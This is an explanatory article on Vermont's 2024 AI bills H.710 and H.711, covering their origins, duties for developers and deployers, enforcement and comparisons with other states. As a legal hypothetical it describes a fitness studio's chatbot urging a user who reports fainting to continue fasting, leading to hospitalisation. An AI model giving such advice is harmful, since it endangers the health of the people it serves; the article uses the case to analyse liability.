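# Vermont's 2024 artificial intelligence bills H.710 and H.711

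## Where the two bills came from

Representative Monique Priestley introduced H.710 and H.711, two bills on artificial intelligence (AI), in the Vermont House of Representatives on 9 January 2024. H.710 would have required companies to guard against discrimination when they use AI to decide matters such as loans, jobs and housing. H.711 would have set a duty of care for AI systems it classed as "inherently dangerous". Neither bill got a committee hearing or became law.

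The Vermont Legislature's web pages list thirteen sponsors for *H.710* (2024) and twelve of the same people for *H.711* (2024). On the day the bills were introduced, the House sent both to its Committee on Commerce and Economic Development, where Priestley was a member. She represented three small towns, Bradford, Fairlee and West Fairlee. She wanted people to see technology as a consumer protection issue, according to *Monique Priestley* (Warn, 2024), a profile for the candidate-training group Emerge Vermont. Most of her paid work had been in technology. She told the privacy consultancy Red Clover Advisors in a late 2025 podcast that she had started in hardware and network administration, moved to web design, and then held most of the jobs at an education software company except sales and back-end engineering.

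One sponsor filed H.710 and H.711 together in the House, but they were different bills with different origins. They are companion bills only in a loose sense. In most American legislatures, a "companion" is a matching bill that a member of the other chamber files so that the House and Senate can work on the same proposal at once. *Vermont House Bill H0711* (2024), an entry in the bill tracker LegiPlex, shows no such companion for H.711.

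### The Connecticut draft and H.710

H.710 grew out of an effort to keep each state from writing its own unrelated AI law. In May 2023 James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, told a reporter that he planned to bring together legislators from around the country to discuss AI. More than 60 of them, from over half the states, began meeting that September, according to Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers*. By early October about 90 legislators and staff from roughly 30 states were meeting every two weeks; Axios' *California leads the country in AI regulation* (2023) describes their goal as a template bill with common definitions and broad guardrails that any state could use as a starting point. The Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank that gets most of its money from the private sector, organised the meetings.

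The model was data privacy law, where a bill from Washington State had served many other states as a first draft. Maroney said that lawmakers had heard "loud and clear" from the technology industry that it disliked a patchwork of state rules. Some of the vocabulary was also already in use. In January 2023, California assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan had introduced AB 331, which would have required yearly impact assessments for automated systems that make "consequential" decisions and banned algorithmic discrimination. The bill did not pass. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, had objected that its definitions were broad enough to cover spreadsheets.

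Pluribus News' *AI regulation frameworks emerge in Va., Vt* (2024) gives the fullest account of what happened next. Maroney shared drafts of his own legislation with Priestley and with Michelle Maldonado, a Virginia delegate and former technology lawyer, while the two were writing their bills. One of Priestley's two bills, H.710, "largely mirrors" Maldonado's, which was filed on the same day. Many clauses in H.710 are nearly identical to those in Maldonado's bill, the Virginia General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Developer Act* (2024), and both bills apply their rules on generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video) from 1 October 2024. The first section of Maroney's bill, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024), would take effect on the same date. The shared date is consistent with the three bills drawing on the same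 drafts, though it doesn't show who wrote which clause.

The sharing had limits. Unlike H.710, Maldonado's bill has a list of exceptions to "high-risk" AI, for example for a system that performs only a narrow procedural task, and a scale of fines that rises to $10,000 for a wilful violation. Even the central definition varied, a fairly large gap between two allies whose aim had been common definitions. Maldonado confined algorithmic discrimination to discrimination that state or federal law already prohibits, while Maroney's text of February 2024 covers any condition in which an automated tool "materially increases the risk" of unjustified different treatment.

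H.710 predates Colorado's AI Act, the first broad state law on high-risk AI, so it cannot be a version of that law, though it is often described as one. Colorado Capitol Watch's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says the Colorado bill was introduced on 10 April 2024 and signed by the governor on 17 May, three and four months after Priestley filed H.710. The two texts are similar because both drew on Maroney's Connecticut bill. That bill failed in 2024, but Pluribus News reported that it became the model for the Colorado law.

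In January 2024, Tatiana Rice, a lawyer at the Future of Privacy Forum, described the Vermont and Virginia bills as the first comprehensive AI legislation of the year. She expected the "first movers" to be "highly influential" in other legislatures because states would want their laws to be consistent with one another. A shared framework did spread, but it came from Connecticut by way of Colorado, and the early Vermont and Virginia bills had little to do with it. In Virginia, a House committee rewrote Maldonado's bill within a month, removing the separate duties for makers of generative AI, and then postponed it until 2025, according to the Virginia General Assembly's *High-risk Artificial Intelligence Developer Act* (2024).

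By October 2024 the working group had grown to more than 200 lawmakers from at least 45 states, and the Future of Privacy Forum (2024) listed Maldonado and Robert Rodriguez, the Colorado bill's Senate sponsor, as members of the group's steering committee. Critics of state AI laws then accused the Forum of importing European-style regulation. The Forum denied this and said no government grant had paid for its work with the group, but it withdrew in February 2025. Two months later Maroney said the group was "on pause", according to Privacy Daily's *Conn Senator Expects Floor Votes in May on AI Privacy Bills* (2025).

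### The Center for Humane Technology and H.711

H.711 began with the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns against the harmful effects of new technologies. The Center wanted a state to take up comprehensive AI regulation and looked for a sponsor in Vermont, then drafted the bill with Priestley. Camille Carlton, the Center's senior policy manager, told Pluribus News that the Center's experience with social media had informed the bill, which aimed to put responsibility on the largest developers of high-risk products while protecting small businesses and consumers.

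Priestley said in January 2024 that, of her two bills, she would give H.711 priority over H.710. Later accounts tend to put H.710 first, probably because it looks so much like the laws that other states went on to debate.

Carlton gave Vermont's reputation for strong consumer laws as the reason for choosing it. The state had also set up a task force on AI in 2018, one of the first in the country, and in 2022 the legislature created an advisory council and a Division of Artificial Intelligence within the state's digital services agency. Vermont's law on data brokers, the firms that collect and sell personal information, had also made the state known among privacy specialists. Priestley told Red Clover Advisors that people often mentioned it to her first when she travelled. In 2024 she argued that Vermont was small enough to be "nimble" and could move quickly.

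### Legal terms in the bills

Both bills distinguish developers, who build or substantially modify AI systems, from deployers, who use or operate them. If a software firm writes a program that ranks job applications and a supermarket chain uses it to choose whom to interview, the firm is the developer and the chain is the deployer. If the chain substantially modifies the program, it becomes a developer too. The distinction matters because the firm knows how it built and tested the program, but only the chain knows which applicants it turned away. BSA, a trade group for business software companies, had been recommending since 2021 that AI laws treat developers and deployers separately. It called the Vermont and Virginia bills' use of this approach a positive step, but asked for improvements.

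Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law. It requires the precautions that a sensible person would take against foreseeable harm. A shopkeeper whose customers track in snow ought to mop the floor or put down a mat. If she does and somebody slips anyway, she has probably met the standard, because it tests her conduct and doesn't require her to guarantee the result. What counts as reasonable depends on what people in the trade know at the time, so courts will have a good deal to work out for a technology as new as generative AI.

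Legislators can make such disputes easier to decide by adding a rebuttable presumption, a conclusion that the court must accept unless the other side disproves it. Under existing Vermont law, for example, if a shop advertises a snowblower at $400 and then refuses to sell it at that price, the court presumes that the shop intended to break the consumer protection law. The shop must then prove otherwise, perhaps by showing that the newspaper misprinted the price. A presumption can also favour a company. The Virginia committee's rewrite of Maldonado's bill would have presumed that a high-risk system met the related legal requirements if it conformed to AI standards.

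An impact assessment is a written account of an AI system's purpose, data, risks and safeguards. For example, before using a scoring program to screen tenants, a landlord would write down what the score is for, what information goes into it, whether it might give lower scores to applicants of a particular race or with a particular disability, and what the landlord will do about that. Writing the assessment may reveal a problem early, and if something goes wrong later, an investigator can ask for the document to see what the landlord knew.

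Many companies were already doing work of this kind under the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published in January 2023. The framework is voluntary guidance on finding, measuring and managing the risks of an AI system. A bank might use it to decide who is responsible for its credit-scoring model, how often to test the model for errors, and when to switch it off. Maldonado's bill used the framework as a legal standard, requiring each deployer to have a risk management programme at least as stringent as the NIST framework or another recognised one. Carlton said that H.711 was also organised around the NIST framework.

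Some statutes allow only a public official to bring a case. Maldonado's bill, for example, gave that power to Virginia's Attorney General alone. A private right of action allows the harmed person to sue without waiting for the state. The University of Vermont's *Vermont Law* notes give the example of a car buyer in Vermont, who can sue the seller directly if the car is not what the seller described, even if the seller is a private individual. Supporters of such rights point out that an attorney general's office has few lawyers and many duties. Businesses tend to fear the number of suits and the cost of defending even weak ones.

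### The Vermont Consumer Protection Act

The car buyer's right comes from Vermont's 1967 Consumer Protection Act. Its core is one deliberately broad sentence in section 2453 of Title 9, which outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce." The Vermont Legislature's *Practices prohibited; antitrust and consumer protection* also directs Vermont courts to follow federal courts' and the Federal Trade Commission's interpretations of the similar phrase in federal law.

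Deciding whether a practice is unfair can take a long argument. Legislators can avoid this argument by stating in a more specific law that any violation of it counts as an unfair act under section 2453. They did so for contracts that renew automatically. If a gym sells a one-year membership that renews for another year, it must print the renewal terms in bold, get the customer's separate agreement to them, and send a reminder between 30 and 60 days before the deadline. Skipping the reminder is by itself an unfair and deceptive act.

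This shortcut also makes all the older act's remedies available. Under the Vermont Legislature's *Restraining prohibited acts*, the Attorney General can ask a court to stop the practice, order refunds, make the company pay for the investigation, and impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for each unfair act. Under section 2461, consumers can recover their losses or the price they paid, reasonable lawyers' fees, and exemplary damages (a sum meant to punish) of up to three times the price. Someone who paid $5,000 for a misdescribed car could recover the $5,000 and up to $15,000 more.

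The private remedy is limited to consumers, and the act defines a consumer as a person who buys, leases or otherwise agrees to pay for goods or services for a household, farm or business, and not for resale. The gym customer fits this definition. A job applicant screened out by a ranking program does not obviously fit, because she bought nothing from the employer or from the firm that wrote the program. The user of a free chatbot is in a similar position, and damages of three times the price paid would be zero. A bill that relied on the act without changing its definition of a consumer could leave out many of the people whom AI decisions affect most.

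### Vermont's two-year term

Vermont's legislature works in two-year terms. A bill that has not passed by the end of the first year carries over to the second, but any bill still unfinished at the end of the second year dies, and a sponsor who still wants it must reintroduce it under a new number. The old numbers are then reused. LegiScan's *VT H0710* shows that H.710 in the 2021–2022 term was a bill about landfills, which also died.

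Priestley filed her AI bills in January 2024, the second year of the legislature's two-year term, so they had only one session to pass. By her account, a Vermont session usually runs from the first week of January to about Mother's Day in May, with meetings from Tuesday to Friday. She told Red Clover Advisors that this was too little time for even one legislator to master a complicated technology bill, let alone a committee, both chambers and the governor. LegiScan's *VT H0711* (2024) lists the bill's final status as "Introduced - Dead" and its last action as the referral to committee on 9 January.

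## H.710: duties to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI

Most of H.710, the Vermont General Assembly's 29-page *An act relating to regulating developers and deployers* (2024), concerns AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Two sections cover generative AI, regardless of what people use it for, and summaries of the bill often omit them.

Suppose a Vermont employer has 200 applications for ten warehouse jobs. It licenses a program that reads résumés and ranks the applicants from most to least promising, and a manager then chooses whom to interview. Under H.710, the vendor that wrote the program is its developer. The employer is a deployer only if the program is a high-risk system, because the bill defines a deployer as someone who uses such a system to make a consequential decision.

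### The "controlling factor" test

H.710 treats an AI system as high-risk if it makes a consequential decision or is a "controlling factor" in one. Decisions about employment are consequential. If a program ranks job applicants for a manager but doesn't hire or reject anybody by itself, whether it is high-risk depends on how far its ranking controls the manager's decision. H.711 has a wider definition that includes five more kinds of use.

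Suppose the manager reads only the top 30 of the 200 résumés the program ranked. For the applicant in 150th place, the ranking determined the outcome, because no person looked at her application. For the top 30, the manager's reading probably counts for more than the ranking. If the manager instead reads all 200 and treats the ranking as one consideration among several, it is hard to call the program a controlling factor for any applicant.

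A ranking probably counts as controlling the decision when it works as a cut-off, though a company's lawyer could reasonably have argued otherwise, because a person chose every interviewee. The test is also awkward for the vendor, which has to prepare its documents before it knows how each buyer will use the program. An employer could try to escape the bill simply by adopting a policy that a manager makes every final choice.

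Other states soon moved to broader wording. Connecticut's bill still used "controlling factor" when the state Senate sent it to the Judiciary Committee on 17 April 2024, according to *Senate Refers Amended AI Bill to Judiciary Committee* (2024) by CBIA, the state's main business association. The version the Senate passed a week later covered any system that is a "substantial factor" in the decision, according to CBIA's *Senate Approves Sweeping AI Legislation*. Colorado's 2024 act used the same phrase, which under almost any interpretation covers a ranking that keeps 170 résumés from being read.

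Colorado's 2026 replacement law removes most of the doubt. It applies when a system's output "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The statute's example of this is ranking, according to a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). California's rules on automated decisions, by contrast, cover only systems that substantially replace human judgement, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC*. A system falls outside them if a reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it with the other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. The manager who reads all 200 résumés could meet that test, but the one who stops at 30 would have trouble meeting it for the other 170.

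### What the vendor and the employer would have had to do

Section 1002 of H.710 requires the vendor to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Suppose its hiring program learned from records of past hires and gives low scores to résumés with employment gaps. People who have left work to raise children or because of illness have more of these gaps, so the program might rank women and disabled applicants lower without processing anyone's sex or medical history. A careful vendor would look for this pattern before selling the program and correct it or warn buyers. The vendor would still have met the standard if some bias remained that no sensible precaution would have caught.

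The vendor must also publish a statement about its high-risk systems and give the employer documentation. The documentation probably matters more, because the employer has to assess a product that it didn't build and can't take apart. A trade-secret exception lets the vendor withhold some information. This might well include the exact weight the program gives to a gap in employment, which a worried employer would most like to know. The vendor could instead provide test results showing how different groups fare in the ranking. Even so, an exception like this tempts companies to label too much information a trade secret.

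The employer's duties are in section 1003, which would have required a risk management programme at least as strict as the NIST framework. The framework sets no threshold for compliance, so an employer with a single ranking program would have had to work out for itself what "at least as strict" meant.

The employer must also write an impact assessment before it uses the program, again every year, and within 45 days of a significant update. If the employer started on 1 September, it would need one assessment by that day and another a year later. If the vendor significantly changed the scoring on 1 March, the employer would have until 15 April to assess the new version. An employer can fill ten warehouse jobs in less than 45 days, so the changed program could rank and eliminate the applicants for those jobs before anyone had recorded whether the change was safe.

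Finally, the employer must notify the individual. The notice would tell the applicant in 150th place that software had a part in the decision, which she would otherwise have little chance of learning, but it would not get her résumé read. Under Connecticut's bill, a person could get an explanation of an adverse decision, correct the personal data behind it, and appeal for human review, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Setting the Stage*. Colorado's 2024 act also required deployers to let people correct data or appeal, according to law.co.il's *New AI and Privacy Laws in Colorado, Vermont, Minnesota, and Maryland*. For a rejected applicant, the lack of such rights is the largest practical difference between H.710 and similar measures.

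BSA, the software trade group that welcomed the separate duties for developers and deployers, had also asked in 2021 for impact assessments of high-risk systems, which H.710 requires. But Matt Lenz, who ran BSA's state lobbying, told Pluribus News that the bills needed further work "to ensure they work in practice". He named no particular changes in his published statement. One obvious candidate is clarifying what counts as a "controlling factor", since a vendor needs to know whether its product is high-risk to know which duties it has.

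### Generative AI and the European Parliament's draft

Section 1004 puts duties on makers of generative AI, whether or not the AI is used in a consequential decision. If the résumé vendor built a model to write rejection letters, the section would apply to that model even though it wouldn't decide whom to reject. If the vendor licensed another company's model and left it substantially unchanged, the duties would presumably stay with the company that made it.

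The section calls for watermarks, which let software detect where AI-generated material came from. It also requires independent testing and appropriate "corrigibility", a term from AI safety research for how readily people can correct a system or shut it down. Section 1005 would have required search engines and social media platforms to label synthetic content. The two sections complement each other, since a watermark does the public little good unless somebody looks for it and displays the result. But a platform can label only what it can recognise, and material from a developer that ignored Vermont law might carry no watermark.

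The word "corrigibility" is rare in legislation, and its use in section 1004 of H.710 points to the section's origin. On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament adopted its amendments to the EU's planned *Artificial Intelligence Act* (European Parliament, 2023). One amendment added Article 28b on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that underlie products such as ChatGPT. Its main requirements, quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine (2023), were that developers use only datasets "subject to appropriate data governance measures" and reach "appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity". Section 1004(b)(2) matches the article on both points.

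H.710's definition of a foundation model, in section 1001(9), also matches the Parliament's. The Parliament's version describes a model that is "trained on broad data at scale", is designed for general output, and can be adapted to a wide range of distinctive tasks. Inside Privacy (2023), a law firm's blog, quoted this definition at the time. Together, the shared definition and the shared list that includes "corrigibility" are strong evidence of borrowing, though one match alone might be an accident.

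Priestley may have taken the language from the European text or from the draft that Maroney shared with her. The critics who complained of imported European regulation were right that this part of H.710 borrowed from Europe, but the wording doesn't show that the Future of Privacy Forum was involved.

H.710 applies the borrowed duties to makers of generative AI, whereas the Parliament imposed them on developers of foundation models and added further duties for models that generate text, images, audio or video. The Parliament's text was also a negotiating position for talks with the EU's governments and the European Commission. Nobody had yet settled what an appropriate level of corrigibility was, and in Vermont the Attorney General and a judge would have had to decide.

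### Enforcement by the Attorney General alone

Under section 1007, only the Attorney General could have enforced H.710. From October 2024 to March 2026, a company would have had 60 days to correct a violation before facing a lawsuit. For example, an employer that had never written its impact assessment could have avoided a lawsuit by writing one within the 60 days.

The act was to take effect in July 2024, only weeks after a normal legislative session ends, but the cure period was to start in October. For any duty that applied from the first day, companies would have had no right to cure violations in the first three months, when they were least familiar with the law and most likely to make innocent mistakes. This looks like a drafting error that a committee would probably have caught, perhaps left over from a draft with a different starting date.

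The bill also gives a company a defence, but only if it complies with the NIST framework, takes feedback from users, cures the violation through red teaming within 30 days, and notifies the state. Red teaming means deliberately attacking or misusing a system to find its faults. Suppose a rejected applicant complains, and the vendor finds the bias in its ordinary sales records and removes it within a week. The vendor has done what a legislator would presumably want, but it could lose the defence because it did no red teaming. The defence suits a large AI laboratory with a red team much better than a small software firm.

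Read literally, the presumption of reasonable care is circular. A developer gets the presumption by complying with a section of the bill that itself requires reasonable care, so the developer must prove that it was careful before the court will presume that it was, and the presumption gives it no benefit. A court would probably avoid this problem by looking only at the section's concrete duties, such as supplying documentation. The summary of Colorado's 2024 act on the bill-tracking site Plural Policy describes that act's presumption as one a developer earns by meeting "specified provisions", including disclosures to deployers.

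The best argument for leaving enforcement to the Attorney General is that much of H.710 is vague. One office can choose sensible first cases, apply "controlling factor" consistently, and let a company fix an honest mistake, whereas hundreds of private plaintiffs would have reason to test every ambiguity at once. The political argument was that a Vermont data privacy bill with a private right of action faced a possible veto from Governor Phil Scott in the spring of 2024, and law.co.il identified that right as the likely reason.

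The argument against H.710 is that the people it was meant to protect could not have sued under it. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, makes the same objection to Colorado's present law. The applicant in 150th place could presumably still have sued under ordinary employment discrimination law, but the vendor and the employer would have held most of the evidence. A right to sue under Vermont's Consumer Protection Act would have helped her only if the legislature had also widened that act's definition of a consumer.

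Businesses don't entirely trust an official's discretion either. In 2026 Colorado's Attorney General said he would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted to the new law. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, replied for the US Chamber of Commerce that the statement doesn't bind future enforcement and gives companies nothing definite to plan around. H.710's fixed cure period answers part of that objection, but it doesn't help the applicant. She also has no right to appeal within the company under H.710, so the lack of a right to sue matters more than it would have under Connecticut's bill.

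### Virginia, Connecticut and Colorado

Maldonado's bill in Virginia, HB 747, would have delayed deployers' duties until 1 July 2026, according to the Virginia General Assembly, two years after H.710 was to take effect. Virginia employers would have had time to see how vendors documented their products before writing their own assessments. A committee put HB 747 off to 2025, and the legislature passed a successor, HB 2094, on 20 February 2025. Hunton (2025), a law firm's note, shows that HB 2094 used the term "substantial factor" and took into account what a system was intended to do, which would have made things easier for vendors. The bill did not become law, and AGORA's *Virginia HB2094 (High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer And Deployer Act)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, lists it as defunct.

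Connecticut's SB 2 got further in 2024 than either of Vermont's January bills. It passed the Senate 24 to 12 in April, with every Republican opposed, according to StateScoop's *Connecticut Senate passes unique bill on private sector AI use*. The House put it on its calendar the next day but took no further action. Maroney's 2025 version passed the Senate only after an amendment removed many of the duties on developers and deployers and the language on general-purpose AI, according to CBIA's *Senate Amends AI Bill, But Concerns Remain* (2025). Connecticut enacted an AI law in 2026. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that the law's first duties began on 1 October, including a requirement that employers disclose in formal layoff notices whether AI was involved.

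Colorado's SB 24-205, as signed in May 2024, is the closest of the three to H.710's rules on high-risk AI. Like H.710, it requires reasonable care and impact assessments and lets only the Attorney General enforce it. According to the National Law Review, its list of consequential decisions differs from H.710's by leaving out criminal justice and including legal services and essential government services. The act (Colorado General Assembly, *An Act Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2024) defines algorithmic discrimination in terms of "unlawful" differences in treatment, while H.710 refers to unjustified ones. H.710 could therefore have reached some differences that no existing law forbids. Unlike H.710, Colorado's act also did not require watermarks or independent testing for generative AI.

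The Colorado act never took effect. In April 2026 a federal magistrate judge paused its enforcement after Elon Musk's company xAI sued with the support of the US Justice Department, as Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* reported. The legislature repealed the act in May and replaced it with SB 26-189, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. But the judge's order also bars enforcement of the new law until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction.

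The new law drops the duty of care, risk management programmes and impact assessments that were central to H.710. Still, only the Attorney General can enforce it. It also keeps a 60-day cure period, but only until 2030 and with exceptions for knowing or repeated violations. It has no exemption for small organisations. In Colorado, the applicant in 150th place would get a notice within 30 days explaining the program's role in her rejection. She could correct factual errors in her data, but not the program's score. Where commercially reasonable, she could also ask for review by a trained person with authority to overturn the decision.

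## H.711: a duty of care for "inherently dangerous" AI

H.711 is 14 pages long, about half the length of H.710, but it covers far more AI and lets harmed consumers sue. Its main rule requires developers and deployers of an "inherently dangerous" system to use reasonable care to prevent nine kinds of harm. The category includes a good deal of everyday software.

### What counts as inherently dangerous

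H.711 classifies an AI system as inherently dangerous if it is a high-risk system, a dual-use foundational model or a generative AI system.

H.711, like H.710, counts systems used in consequential decisions as high-risk. It adds systems that sort people by race, religion or similar traits, run critical infrastructure, work in vehicles, medical devices or product safety systems, influence elections, or collect biometric data (such as face scans) without consent. H.710 requires a system to be a "controlling factor" in the decision, while H.711 requires only that somebody uses it in making the decision, or foreseeably might. The manager who reads all 200 résumés and gives the ranking little weight is therefore still using a high-risk system under H.711.

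A credit-scoring tool is therefore inherently dangerous, because lenders use it to decide who gets credit. Driver-assistance software that keeps a car in its lane qualifies because it works in a vehicle. A small text generator that writes product descriptions for a furniture shop also qualifies, even though it makes no important decisions about people, because it is generative AI and H.711 sets no minimum size for generative AI. A chess engine falls outside the definition, because choosing moves in a game isn't a high-risk use and the engine is too specialised to be a dual-use model. Somebody could argue that a list of moves is generated text, but I expect most judges would firmly reject that argument. If the maker added a chatbot to explain the moves, the combined product would be covered.

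H.711 sets no minimum size for generative AI, which makes its dual-use category largely redundant. A model counts as dual-use only if it has at least 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. A language model with 9 billion parameters is too small to be dual-use, but the bill still classes it as inherently dangerous because it generates text. The same is true of OpenAI's GPT-2, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters. The dual-use category matters mainly for large models that aren't generative, such as one that only predicts how infectious a mutated virus would be.

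The dual-use definition resembles the one in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. As quoted by CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, the order's definition covers models that are trained on broad data, have "at least tens of billions of parameters", and perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or could easily be modified to do so. H.711's threshold of 10 billion parameters is lower and easier to apply. Lawyers could argue about whether a model with 12 billion parameters has "tens of billions", but it clearly meets H.711's threshold.

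The order used its definition to make developers report to the federal government, while H.711 would have exposed them to lawsuits. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but this would not have affected H.711, which wrote out its own definition. An order he signed in 2026 revives some similar tasks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

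H.711's breadth is hardest to defend where it covers small firms. Its stated intent is to leave out small businesses that use off-the-shelf products, but it contains no general exemption for them. The furniture shop could have two employees and still be a deployer. A judge can use a statement of intent to interpret an unclear clause, but the definition of a deployer is fairly clear. The Center for Humane Technology's *A Framework for Incentivizing Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development and Use* defines inherently dangerous AI more narrowly, as dual-use foundation models and high-risk systems, so the furniture shop's text generator would fall outside it. The framework and H.792, Priestley's 2026 bill, both expressly exclude small businesses from their definitions of a deployer. Since the Center helped draft H.711 and had named protecting small businesses as an aim, the lack of an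 exemption may well have been an oversight.

### Care, testing and filings

The duty of care in section 2495e covers nine harms, including crimes; discrimination; physical, financial and psychological injury; and the exploitation of people who are vulnerable because of age or disability.

The list matters because ordinary negligence law imposes a duty to avoid causing purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, calls the result a "remedial black-hole problem". If a careless developer's AI sales agent defrauds a customer, or its chatbot distresses a child with sexualised conversation, existing negligence law may give the victim nothing. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the duty of care to such cases. H.711 would have done much of this in Vermont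 by statute.

Section 2495f requires developers to test a system before selling it and deployers to have a risk management programme. Under section 2495d, the deployer must also file a safety and impact assessment with the state's Division of Artificial Intelligence before deployment and every two years afterwards. For high-risk systems, it must file test results at one, six and 12 months. Repeated tests can show, for example, that a credit-scoring tool has become less accurate as the bank's applicants changed. The furniture shop wouldn't have to file test results, because its text generator isn't high-risk, but it would still have to file the assessment.

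The Division could review the filings but could not refuse a deployment. If the bank reported in its assessment that the tool wrongly rejected many older applicants, it could still start using the tool the next day, and someone would have to go to court to stop it. The filing would at least be a dated record of what the bank knew.

### Who pays when a chatbot causes harm

Sections 2495c, 2495g and 2495h set out the remedies and their limits. A court could order a company to stop a violation or could dissolve it. A Vermont court would generally have no power to dissolve a corporation formed in Delaware or California, so the threat of dissolution would have fallen mostly on local firms, which are more likely to be deployers than developers. Consumers could sue for damages, including punitive damages for intentional violations, whereas H.710 left enforcement to the Attorney General alone.

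Suppose a Vermont fitness studio adds a California company's chatbot to its members' app. A member tells the chatbot that she has fainted twice on her new fasting diet, and it urges her to continue. She collapses and spends a week in the hospital.

She could sue the California company as the developer and the studio as the deployer. Because the chatbot generates text, she would not have to show that it is inherently dangerous. She would have to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable risk and that this failure caused her injury. Dangerous diet advice is easy to foresee, but carelessness is harder to prove because the developer holds the evidence about how it tested the chatbot and whether its staff had seen similar answers. Her lawyer could start with the assessment filed with the state.

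The developer's best defence would be the rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, which it would earn by complying with the bill's requirements. The member might overcome this presumption with test records showing that the chatbot gave the same advice before release. The Center's framework ties its version of the presumption to testing, risk management and disclosure. A company can prove that it did these things without first proving that it was careful, which avoids the circularity in H.710.

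The studio has separate protection if it followed the developer's instructions. It could lose that protection if the instructions limited the chatbot to booking classes and the studio let it advise on diets. If the studio substantially modified the chatbot, it would also become a developer. In *AI Insight Forum*, a statement to the US Senate, Arnold (2023) warned that wealthy developers could use contracts to transfer blame to smaller firms that can neither prevent the harm nor pay for it. Protecting the studio from the member's claim might not stop the developer from using their contract to recover its costs from the studio.

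H.711 also has an exception for a service "specifically requested by a consumer", but it probably wouldn't defeat the member's claim, even though she asked for diet advice and got it. People request nearly everything a chatbot writes, so reading the exception that broadly would remove most chatbots from a bill that deliberately includes generative AI. She also didn't ask for the advice to be careless. The same phrase has a narrower purpose in state privacy laws, including Connecticut's of 2022, where it lets a shop use a customer's address to deliver her order. Still, a committee would have done well to narrow the wording, since a developer would certainly have argued that the exception applied.

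If a court used the Consumer Protection Act's definition of "consumer," the member would qualify because she pays for her membership, but a visitor who tried the chatbot for free might not.

### What "inherently dangerous" means in tort law

A lawyer who read only the bill's title would probably expect a stricter rule. Sections 519 and 520 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American court-made law on injuries, describe strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite. Anyone who carries on such an activity must pay for the harm it causes, even after taking every possible precaution. Courts weigh six factors in deciding whether an activity qualifies, including how great the risk is, whether reasonable care can eliminate it, and how common the activity is.

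Section 427 deals with dangers "inherent" in work done by contractors. If a shop owner hires a demolition firm and its workers carelessly drop bricks on a passer-by, the owner can be liable even if he did nothing wrong himself. Somebody must have been careless, but the owner can't avoid liability by hiring someone else to do the dangerous work.

H.711 follows neither rule. A developer that took reasonable care would owe the injured member nothing. The studio's protection is nearly the opposite of section 427, because a deployer that follows instructions can avoid paying for the developer's carelessness.

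H.711's title better fits an older use of "inherently dangerous". Until the early twentieth century, American courts generally let only the buyer sue a careless manufacturer, with an exception for inherently dangerous goods such as mislabelled poison. Under the exception, manufacturers also owed a duty of care to people other than the buyer, but were still liable only if they were at fault. H.711 similarly uses the label to decide who owes a duty.

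Strict liability for everything in H.711's category would have been hard to justify, because it would have put the furniture shop's text generator under the same liability rule as dynamite. Ramakrishnan points out that the newer *Restatement (Third)* excludes any activity in common usage from the abnormally dangerous class. Generative AI is now about as common as office software.

### Reasonable care or strict liability

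The Center for Humane Technology begins its case for liability with social media companies, which it says released products quickly and spent little on preventing harm because other people suffered the consequences. It expects AI companies to do the same unless the law makes it cheaper to be safe. The Center would put most of the responsibility on developers, since they know how their systems work and can fix a fault once for every customer.

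The comparison has held up fairly well. In 2026 jurors in New Mexico found that Meta had misled consumers about child safety and set the sum it must pay at $375 million. A day later another jury awarded $6 million against two large technology companies. Built In's *Is Tech Facing Its Big Tobacco Moment?* describes these as the first jury verdicts to hold technology companies liable for how they designed their platforms. But the verdicts came under existing law, which weakens the claim in the Center for Humane Technology's *Policy in Action* that consumers have "no meaningful legal recourse" when an AI product harms them. In 2025 a federal judge let Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI and Google over her son's suicide go ahead, and the companies later settled. The better argument for a statute is that courts took many years to reach this point with social media.

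The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, wants a stricter standard than reasonable care. Its model state bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), declares developing the most powerful AI models abnormally dangerous and makes their developers strictly liable for catastrophes. A catastrophe means at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The bill exempts deployers and cancels contracts that would make them cover a developer's liability.

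The Institute argues that reasonable care can't eliminate some risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, and that victims can't prove carelessness when the laboratory holds the evidence. The fitness studio's member faces that second problem too, but the model bill would help her only if the same developer's models seriously injured at least 499 other people within 12 months. H.711 would cover her injury even if no one else were hurt, but she would have to prove fault.

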